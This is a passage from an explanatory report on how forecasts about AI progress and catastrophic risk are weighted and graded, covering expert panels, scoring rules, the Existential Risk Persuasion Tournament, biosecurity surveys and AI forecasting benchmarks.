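If a grader used these ratings as weights, the pathogen question would count almost four times as much as the last question under the superforecasters' ratings, while the last question would count about 80 times as much as the pathogen question under the experts' ratings. Only four to six experts rated each question, and the differences between individual questions weren't statistically significant in either group, so the exact numbers are too uncertain to use. But the choice of panel could clearly affect the weights more than any other choice in setting them.

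A panel's ratings can also go out of date quickly. When seven of the superforecasters answered a follow-up survey several months later, their average estimate of extinction risk had risen to 0.94%, because two of them had roughly quadrupled theirs.

This measure of informativeness reflects how much an answer would change beliefs, whether or not it would change a decision. Answering the question about an attack would remove about 8% of the company's uncertainty about its model, more than any question in the superforecasters' ratings. But the answer would not help the company decide whether to release the model.

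A high rating also doesn't mean that the event would cause more danger. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary was surprised that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a "warning shot" as without one, since a frightening incident might push governments to act. But an incident can be a sign that AI is more dangerous than people thought and still reduce the danger from that point on.

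### Cheaper ways to choose

Interviewing experts and writing questions takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models to propose informative questions about 293 events on the prediction market Polymarket. Each proposed question had to resolve within a given 30-day window. The researchers then measured how far the market's probability moved between the day before the question resolved and the day after.

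More capable models generally proposed better questions. But even the best models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. This suggests that much of the movement came from other news. Dai and colleagues also point out that different measures of informativeness can rank the same questions differently.

Karger and colleagues propose asking teams of top forecasters to predict each other's opinions about which questions are most worth asking. This could penalize someone who alone sees why a question matters, and a similar risk arises when the method is used to score forecasts.

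A single person can also rate questions directly. One forecaster's rubric, in the online post *dimensionalizing forecast value*, favors questions where the answer might change the forecaster's mind, the stakes are high, and the effort will have lasting benefits.

Nuño Sempere did this more systematically in 2021 in *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions*, on the blog Measure is unceasing. Sempere took a random sample of 200 questions and rated each one on three scales:

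- **Decision-relevance**, from 0 for a question that almost certainly won't change any decision to 4 for one that will change a reader's decision directly.
- **Forecasting fit**, from 1 to 4, for how much forecasters can add to what other sources already provide.
- **Scope**, from 0.5 for a minor local detail to 5 for something that affects many nations.

Multiplying the ratings gives a maximum of 80, which ten questions reached. Sempere supposed that good forecasts on each of these were worth about $2,000 a year, scaled this up from the sample to the 1,818 questions on the site with more than ten predictions, and assumed that the top questions provided 80% of the total value:

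$2,000 × 10 × (1,818 / 200) / 0.8 ≈ $225,000 a year.

Sempere calls the work rough, and the $2,000 is a guess. The more useful finding is that most of the questions seemed unlikely to influence any decision directly. Some were too narrow, such as one about the winning time in an Olympic race, and others were about events too large for readers to affect.

A commenter objected to the second reason, arguing that people can prepare for events they can't prevent. The commenter is right. In the release example, the company can't change whether its model is dangerous, but the test result is still worth $0.9 million.

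The scales are a bigger problem for anyone turning such ratings into weights. A global question gets only five times the scope rating of one about a single organization, although it may affect a million times as many people. Another commenter added the ratings instead of multiplying them and found that the order of the top half hardly changed. The order therefore seems robust to that choice, but weights also depend on how much the scores differ.

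### Letting the decision set the score

A grader who knows exactly what decision a forecast is for doesn't need to rate the importance of the questions. The grader can work out what someone who trusted the forecast would have done and measure how badly that would have turned out. Weighing the harm from misses and false alarms at a single threshold was a simple case of this.

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, apply the idea to a health agency that must divide a limited supply, such as hospital beds, among several places. The grader finds the division that would leave the least expected need unmet if the forecast were right. The score, where lower is better, is the need that this division actually leaves unmet, minus the shortage that no division could have avoided.

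Suppose an agency has 10 beds for two towns, and a forecast leads it to send 2 to the first and 8 to the second. The towns turn out to need 1 and 10, so two patients in the second town go without a bed while one bed in the first is empty. With 11 patients and 10 beds, one patient would have gone without however the beds were split, so the score is 2 minus 1, or 1.

The score is proper because an honest forecast leads to the division with the lowest expected loss according to the forecaster's own beliefs. But it isn't strictly proper. In Gerding and colleagues' example, a forecast that doubles the expected need in both towns leads to the same division, so it gets the same score.

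The researchers tested the score on forecasts of US hospital admissions for COVID-19, with a hypothetical supply of 15,000 units to divide among the states. The table shows some of the results for January 3, 2022. The usual score is an approximation of CRPS, averaged over the states.

| Forecast | Usual score | Avoidable unmet need |
|---|---|---|
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 91 | 995 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 102 | 1,358 |
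| CU-select | 133 | 669 |
| Combined forecast | 159 | 873 |
| No forecast, divide by population | – | 865 |

JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best usual score of ten models but the third-worst allocation. Its forecasts were closer to the truth in many states, but allocating supplies based on them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, but they better predicted which states would need the most. Over 13 weeks, only the combined forecast did better than dividing the supply in proportion to population.

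A safety institute could use the same method to grade forecasts by how well they would guide it in dividing its testers among new AI models, but it would need to announce this in advance. Gerding and colleagues show that their score is improper when a grader applies it afterwards to forecasts made for another purpose, which is how they used it. They suggest asking forecasters to submit the allocations too.

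Their method also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. Extra beds don't change how many people are already ill, but a warning about an AI model might lead its developer to fix the problem, which would make a good forecast look like a false alarm. A forecast may also have many users, and Gerding and colleagues doubt that any single score would suit them all, so the grader often still has to choose weights.

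### When the weights change the ranking, and when they don't

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely cited measure of AI progress called the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares ways of estimating it from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks.

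The tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks, and large families can dominate an average. Nguyen and Fithian therefore graded each method's predictions under three weightings. The table compares a family of 16 tasks with a family of one under each weighting.

| Weighting | Weight of each of the 16 tasks | Weight of the whole family |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tasks | 1 | 16 |
| Equal families | 1/16 | 1 |
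| METR's compromise (square root) | 1/4 | 4 |

They combined each weighting with four proper scores: the log score, the Brier score, and the losses from wrong decisions at thresholds near 50% and near 80%. That gave twelve comparisons, all on task families not used to fit the methods.

In all twelve comparisons, Nguyen and Fithian's two new methods had better average scores than their baseline, a simpler method that METR had also tried. The baseline beat METR's original method in eleven. The exception was the score near 50% with equal weights on tasks. This score depends only on the estimated time horizons around the 50% level, which is METR's headline measure. Someone who cared only about that measure and counted every task equally would have preferred the original method to the baseline.

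The twelve comparisons all use the same tasks and AI systems, so winning all of them is weaker evidence than twelve independent wins would be. For most individual systems, the difference between the new methods and the baseline was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But the overall result doesn't depend on which of the three weightings a reader prefers.

The choice of method affects what the time horizons mean. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The estimates changed most for systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

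Rankings of forecasters can be much more fragile. Suppose three people answer the same number of questions on each of three subjects, with these average Brier scores:

| Subject | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Cyberattacks | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Company revenue | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The winner depends on how much each subject counts:

| Weights (biology, cyber, revenue) | Ann | Ben | Cara |
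|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.180 | 0.173 | 0.213 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.148 | 0.168 | 0.196 |
| 1, 3, 1 | 0.188 | 0.164 | 0.216 |

Ben wins if all three subjects have equal weight. Ann wins if biology's weight is above about 1.33 and the other two subjects keep a weight of 1. Cara comes last under any positive weights because she has the worst score on every subject.

### Limiting the power to steer

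An organizer who sets the weights after seeing these scores can make either Ann or Ben the winner and give a respectable reason for the choice. Fixing and publishing the weights before anyone forecasts prevents this and keeps honest reporting the best strategy. But an organizer who knows that Ann is a biologist can still favor her by giving biology questions more weight from the start.

If every question gets equal weight, whoever writes the questions decides how much each topic counts. Doubling the number of biology questions has much the same effect on the average as doubling their weight. When McCaslin and colleagues sorted questions by topic, harms from AI accounted for 20% of the topic labels on the interview questions but only 7% on the platform questions. A plain average over the platform questions would therefore give harms about a third as much weight as one over the interview questions,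 although nobody decided that harms mattered less.

It helps if the people who set the weights don't compete, because forecasters who rate the questions they will later answer have a reason to call their own specialty important. An organizer can also announce several weightings in advance, including one from people worried about AI and one from skeptics, and report the results under all of them. Publishing the scores for each subject lets an official with different priorities calculate the results under their own weighting.

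The safest conclusions are those that hold under every announced weighting, such as Cara's last place, though even these could be due to luck. If the winner changes with the weighting, the organizer should report that instead of declaring a single winner.

This rule gives a lot of power to anyone who can add a weighting to the list. One eccentric weighting that put nearly all the weight on company revenue would deny Ann a clear win. A panel can reduce this problem by agreeing on a range of weights instead of exact numbers. If its members agree only that biology deserves at least twice the weight of each other subject, Ann beats Ben under every weighting they allow. Her lead is smallest when the weights are 2, 1 and 1, where she still wins by 0.16 to 0.17.

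## How have forecasts of dangerous capabilities and AI timelines been graded?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest forecasting contest on threats to humanity, ran from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams and could earn money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organizers, the median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%.

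*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups discussed such questions for four months without materially changing each other's views. An official choosing between the groups might therefore compare their accuracy on the questions that have resolved.

### The AI progress that forecasters missed

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* highlights four tests on which AI did much better than participants expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved.

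| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These averages are a poor way to compare the groups. They cover only tests on which AI did surprisingly well, so someone who always predicted enormous progress would have averaged close to 100%. This is another case of the forecaster's dilemma. Even with a complete set of questions, averaging the probabilities people gave to what happened would reward them for rounding 60% up to 100%, because this average is the improper score from the first section.

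The four results are still some evidence for the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, and if they count as a single outcome, the ratio is closer to three.

Over all 38 questions, the groups were nearly tied. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts came closer on AI, but they did worse on climate technology, where progress was slow. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. (Different experts covered the two subjects.)

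The overall comparison pools forecasts of hydrogen prices with forecasts of AI benchmarks, so a good forecast of one can make up for a bad forecast of the other. Someone who cares mainly about AI needs the scores on all resolved AI questions, including those where AI did no better than expected.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula and no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

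People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw. This is limited evidence that skill and views on risk are unrelated, because luck in a short record makes real correlations look smaller. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2.

An earlier experiment on AI benchmarks had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews forecasts that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected and tracked from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, and still did so in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made the best calibrated forecasts. However, both exercises included the MATH benchmark, so their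 results partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question will be better by only 0.008 if he hasn't, while the experts' will be better by 0.15 if he has.

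### Biological risk: a test passed early and a trial that disappointed

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The participants estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems with laboratory experiments.

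Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

That is a bad miss on a very important question, but it isn't enough to show that the participants generally expected capabilities to arrive too late. The survey covered thirteen AI capabilities, and grading only those that have arrived favors short timelines. It would be fairer to score the forecasts for all thirteen up to a fixed date, using the threshold-weighted CRPS.

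The epidemic forecast itself is nearly impossible to grade. If there is no such epidemic in 2028, a forecast of 0.3% will beat one of 1.5% by 0.0002 on the Brier score. A grader can at least check whether the numbers fit together. If the risk is 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% overall, the chance of the capability can't be above 20%, because 20% × 1.5% already makes 0.3%. That fits the participants' late dates. (These are medians of different people's answers, so the check is rough.)

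After AI had passed the test, a later panel of 77 people still gave a median forecast of 0.3% for a similar event, well below the conditional forecast of 1.5%. This suggests that conditional forecasts can be a poor guide to what forecasters will say when the condition comes true. It doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the later panel was mostly made up of different kinds of specialists and the definition now included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage.

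For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked this later panel to predict the results of a randomized trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. The table shows the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

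| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

On this question, the superforecasters were closest and the virologists were furthest off. Forecasters had expected AI to pass a written test later than it did, and had overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. A grader who saw only one of these results could easily draw the wrong conclusion about who understands biological risk.

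The trial was also small. Those percentages represent about five people in one group and four in the other, and the AI group's result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%. The differences between the groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant, although superforecasters scored best in most reanalyses.

Parry and colleagues also ranked people on twelve questions with known answers, using a scoring rule for forecasts of ranges. The fifteen most accurate gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. When 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

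### Timelines and yearly predictions

The 2025 survey described in the first section also covered benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was basically right on two of them, fairly close on two more and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* sums this up as "about right on benchmarks". That is accurate if all five benchmarks count equally, but the one large miss was on the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. If the error on each of the other four were 3 points, the average error would be 6.4 points with equal weights and about 15 points if Cybench counted ten times as much as each of the others.

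In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), forecasters check the first year of their own scenario, AI 2027, which describes AI progress from 2025 to 2027 in detail. They could compare its dates and numbers with events, but a scenario describes one path and doesn't give a probability for each step. Forecasters could think that path more likely than any other and still expect it to be wrong, so no proper scoring rule applies unless they also state probabilities.

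Early grading can mislead as well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best AI models would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra judged the forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". The longest time horizon so far can only rise, so before the deadline a reviewer can show that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high.

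In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the most ambitious project of this kind, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts (*Introducing LEAP*). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. Scores should therefore show real differences between panelists once enough questions resolve. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* leaves identifying the most accurate panelists for later.

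A forecast with a distant deadline may take years to grade. On one of the panel's questions, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each.

If the answer is yes, this 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, whether success comes in the first year or in 2039. An expert who spread the 60% evenly over fifteen years would have given each year only 4%, so a very early success would be a big surprise. A full timeline forecast would show that surprise, which the Brier score here does not reflect.

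Asking the panel the same question again gives a partial check on its forecasts before the outcome is known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's eighth wave repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. Coherent forecasters can't expect to revise their probabilities in a particular direction. If they expect their forecast next year to be 70% on average, they should say 70% now. One revision is weak evidence, but a panel that moves the same way in wave after wave was probably too slow to update.

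Precise wording matters as much as the score. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* found that the institute had misreported a question whose answer would depend on other people's views, and the institute corrected it. If a forecaster expects 30% of a future panel to describe AI progress as rapid, that 30% isn't the probability that progress will be rapid, because the forecaster might be almost certain that most of the panel will describe it differently.

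### Grading forecasts against other forecasts

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay forecasters, so the persuasion tournament used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing people with good records into two independent groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the square of the error. Someone who expects the other group to research the question carefully can best predict its median by doing the same.

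When forecasters are rewarded for agreeing, their answers depend on what they expect of each other. In one of the paper's examples, three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. Each of these answers is stable, because nobody gains by changing theirs once the others have settled on it. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious work, and that such work leads to the same number, only 500 million is stable.

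Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 members of the public, who predicted ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third through a random draw. The table shows each group's median error on a standardized scale where lower is better.

| Group | Error of best guess | Error across five percentiles |
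|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prize for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters, prize for accuracy | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On best guesses, the reciprocal group did as well as the group with a prize for accuracy (p = 0.40) and better than the random-draw group. On the second measure it did worse than the accuracy group (p = 0.03), but that measure is unsound because it penalizes people for admitting uncertainty. It adds up the squared distances between the outcome and a forecaster's 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. In the paper's example, someone gives temperatures of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees and the outcome is 75, for a total of 1,125. Someone who answered 80 five times would get 125.

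A bigger difference between this experiment and the tournament is that participants in the experiment predicted the estimates of a separate panel with a proven record, not each other's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this is closer to proxy scoring, which uses a good outside estimate in place of the answer. Nobody knows whose estimate of the risk of human extinction is good enough to use this way.

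Reciprocal scoring can also reward an error that everyone shares. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 5%, but both groups have read the same mistaken paper and say 0.5%. Everyone who says 0.5% gets a perfect score, and someone who spots the mistake and predicts 5% gets the worst score. Larger groups and larger prizes don't help. Karger and colleagues present a model in which people do best by reporting their own estimates, but it assumes that those estimates are right on average.

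They propose using large teams to address the problem of private knowledge. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. This works for an article that convinces everyone who reads it, but helps much less with an argument about AI that most readers find unpersuasive, whether or not it is correct.

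Shared errors could be very large when probabilities are tiny. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader noted that members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, but if a question's format shifts everyone's answers, reciprocal scoring won't reveal it.

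In the tournament, people who predicted others well tended to see less risk. Hadshar gives these medians for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| | Everyone in the group | Top fifth by reciprocal score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

The right-hand column is not necessarily the better forecast. It includes only five experts and sixteen superforecasters. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they know, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which lowers their reciprocal scores even if they are right about AI.

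The tournament asked people for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts, so they could give an unusual opinion without hurting their score. But this also meant the score gave them no reason to think hard about their own forecasts.

### Warnings that work

A good forecast can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose an AI model has a 10% chance of contributing to a disaster, and safeguards would lower this to 1%. A government will require the safeguards only if a trusted forecaster puts the chance above 5%. Any forecast above 5% then lowers the chance to 1%, and any other forecast leaves it at 10%, so no forecast can match the chance that results from it.

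The Brier score is no longer proper here, because the proof that it is proper assumes that a report doesn't change the outcome. The forecaster's expected score is 0.018 for reporting 10%, 0.098 for reporting 1% and about 0.0115 for reporting just over 5%, the lowest forecast that makes the government act. A rival whom the government ignores can report 1% and expect a score of 0.0099, which is better than the forecaster whose warning worked can expect.

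A grader can instead ask for two forecasts, one assuming safeguards and one assuming none, and cancel the one whose condition doesn't hold. The biorisk survey asked for both. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protections against misuse of AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%, almost as low as the baseline estimate.

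If governments adopt those safeguards, only the 0.4% forecast can be scored. Someone who had tried to frighten them into acting by saying 20% instead of 1.25% for the case without safeguards would face no penalty. The exaggeration would also make that forecast less likely to be scored. Outcomes can test both forecasts fairly only if the safeguards are assigned at random, which no government would do.

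Pairs of conditional forecasts can also give the wrong idea of whether safeguards work. *Reciprocal Scoring* gives the example of mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when many people are dying. The same could happen with AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the threat is serious and an 80% chance that it is mild, and safeguards always cut the risk by four-fifths:

| Threat | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Chance that governments adopt them |
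|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 5% | 1% | 90% |
| Mild | 0.1% | 0.02% | 10% |

An honest forecaster will then say that the risk is 0.70% if governments adopt safeguards and 0.23% if they don't. A reader who thought the safeguards caused the difference would conclude that they triple the risk. Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if a government adopted a policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This removes the confusion, but the government will either adopt the policy or not, so nobody can resolve the questions for both cases.

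Questions about test results avoid much of this. Active Site removed the biological safeguards from some of the models in its trial, so a company that blocked dangerous requests in response to a warning wouldn't have changed what those models could do. Test results also arrive within months. A company could still change the result by keeping virology out of its training data, but then the test would correctly show a less capable model.

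The weak point is inferring harm from test results. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A repeat trial could show who best predicted the success rates, but not whether a fivefold higher success rate in the laboratory more than doubles the risk of an outbreak.

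### When regulators ask for forecasts

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, requires companies that sign it to define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. An estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The code doesn't set a scoring rule for these estimates. Companies give their full safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office but can publish only summaries, which could leave outsiders with no estimates to grade.

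A range of dates can't be graded unless the company says how likely the range is to contain the actual date. If that chance is 80%, with 10% on either side, a proper score is the range's width in years plus ten times the number of years by which the actual date falls outside it, and lower scores are better. A company that says January 2027 to January 2030 scores 3 if the model arrives within that range and 13 if it arrives in January 2026. A company that says January 2026 to January 2032 scores 6 in both cases.

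The regulator would also have to settle in advance who decides that a model has reached a tier, because a company that chooses when to run the tests can make an estimate of a late date come true by delaying them.

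## How are AI forecasting systems graded and trained?

Benchmarks for AI forecasting systems often weight some questions more than others, openly or by accident. These weights usually reflect difficulty or balance rather than importance.

### What the weights in current benchmarks stand for

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI models with people on a regular supply of new questions about real events. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) lists ForecastBench's early Brier scores as 0.122 for the best AI models, which could see the crowd's forecasts, and 0.096 for superforecasters. By July 2026 the Institute was reporting that AI had probably caught up with the superforecasters.

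ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score, which makes it fairer to compare forecasters who answered different questions. Forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, but the adjustment doesn't give important questions more weight. The questions are also unevenly spread across topics. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reproduces a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from a database of armed conflicts and 297 were about health and biology.

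FutureX, a benchmark for AI agents that search the web, explicitly weights its questions by difficulty. When it launched in 2025, its four tiers, from easiest to hardest, counted for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the overall score. An easy question about a dangerous capability would therefore count for less than a hard one about a film's box office.

Foresight Arena takes about seven questions per round from the prediction market Polymarket. It averages the Brier scores within each round and then averages the rounds, so a question counts more than twice as much if only three in its round resolve than if all seven do. The organizers choose markets with heavy trading and recent activity, so questions are selected by popularity. They also leave out markets that haven't resolved by scoring time. If a market can resolve early to yes but not to no, this gives agents a reason to exaggerate the chance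 of a yes.

Agents also get an Alpha Score, which is the Brier score of the market price minus the agent's own Brier score. An agent that copies the market gets zero. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends this kind of comparison, because an AI model can otherwise match human forecasters by copying them.

It takes many questions to show that an agent beats the market. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov consider fifty-fifty questions on which the agent typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.02, the grader needs about 350 questions, and for a lead of 0.01 about 1,400. If one of the 350 had a weight of 100, the effective number of questions would fall to about 19, and the grader could reliably detect only leads of about 0.08 or more. (The leaderboard in the paper is a simulation that uses the names of real models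 as placeholders, so it is no guide to how good those models are.)

### Grading against the true probability

In the real world, a grader sees only whether an event happened, not how likely it was. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about simulated worlds: a city-building game, the strategy game FreeCiv and an epidemic model. The researchers pause a simulation, give the AI model a written report on its state, and ask what will happen next. They typically replay the simulation 1,000 times from the same point. If a civilization loses a city in 30 of those replays, the true probability is about 3%.

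The grader can then measure regret directly, so the score doesn't depend on the luck of a single outcome. This is especially useful for forecasts of rare events, which might otherwise take thousands of questions to grade. Lee and colleagues use Brier regret for events with a probability between 5% and 95%, and log regret for those at 5% or below.

They tested 24 models. In the city game, every model overestimated rare events. Each model's average forecast was between 5% and 30%, while the true average was 1.5%. The same five models led on both rare and ordinary events. In FreeCiv, though, models that did well on rare events tended to do badly on the rest. The table shows some of the FreeCiv results, with ranks out of 24, and an overall skill score that combines nine sets of questions from all three simulations.

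| Model | Overall skill (higher is better) | Brier regret, ordinary events | Log regret in bits, rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.42 | 0.117 (6th) | 0.398 (19th) |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.42 | 0.130 (10th) | 0.248 (8th) |
| Claude Fable | +0.25 | 0.166 (20th) | 0.206 (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.18 | 0.173 (22nd) | 0.151 (1st) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.08 | 0.103 (1st) | 0.397 (18th) |

In FreeCiv, the models that did best on rare events were those that gave low probabilities to everything. A grader who cared mostly about rare events would choose Claude Sonnet 5, yet on events with at least a 95% chance, its Brier regret was 0.55, compared with 0.23 for always forecasting 50%. Putting most of the weight on rare events can therefore reward models for consistently low forecasts, even if they can't tell which dangers are real.

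The overall skill score weights each of the nine sets equally, for balance. Weighting each simulation equally instead moves some models by up to four places in the ranking. Even with equal weights, the sets don't have equal influence, because the models' results vary about six times as much on some sets as on others.

Good results in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. The models' overall skill in the simulation had a rank correlation of 0.90 with their results on Metaculus' AI benchmark, but only 0.37 with their results on ForecastBench. At least one weakness did carry over, as the models set their 75th percentiles too low in both settings. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile a quarter of the time, but they did so 56% of the time for FreeCiv forecasts 150 turns ahead and 82% of the time for forecasts of historical US measles cases 20 weeks ahead. This is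 a concern for anyone using AI to forecast fast-growing quantities.

### How choosing questions by their true probability can mislead

Lee and colleagues choose their rare-event questions by true probability, before drawing any outcomes. This avoids the forecaster's dilemma, in which the grader picks out the disasters that happened, but choosing questions this way can still make a good forecaster look bad.

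They explain the problem with a simple model. Suppose the grader has a large pool of possible questions whose true probabilities average q̄, and the written report gives no clue about which are likelier. The best forecast for every question in the pool is then q̄. But suppose the grader picks questions so that their true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The forecaster's expected Brier regret on these is

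1/12 + (q̄ − 1/2)².

The 1/12 is the variance of evenly spread probabilities, and the rest is the penalty for expecting the wrong average. If the pool averages 20%, the forecaster's regret is 0.173, while someone who always says 50% has a regret of only 0.083. The good forecaster scores worse because the grader has discarded most of the unlikely events without saying so.

This concern applied to FreeCiv. For each time horizon, Lee and colleagues took 30 questions from each of five equal bands between 5% and 95%, although the possible questions clustered near the ends of that range. All 24 models did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which had a regret of 0.075.

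To check whether the selection of questions caused this result, they weighted each question by the number of similar candidates divided by the number chosen. For example, if they had picked 30 questions out of 600, each would count 20 times. They also rescaled the weights to keep the mix of topics the same. The constant 50% forecast got worse, with a regret of 0.096, but it still beat every model. The models' average regret rose only from 0.141 to 0.143, and their ranking stayed almost the same.

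So the selection wasn't the main reason the models lost. The overall correlation between their forecasts and the true probabilities was only 0.19. Even before the reweighting, a simple forecaster that used the average for similar questions in other games did slightly better than the constant 50% forecast, scoring 0.074.

The decision to grade rare and ordinary events separately also depends on the true probability, and the weights can't undo it. A constant forecast of 5% beat every model on the rare events, but only because whoever chose it knew that none of those events had a probability above 5%.

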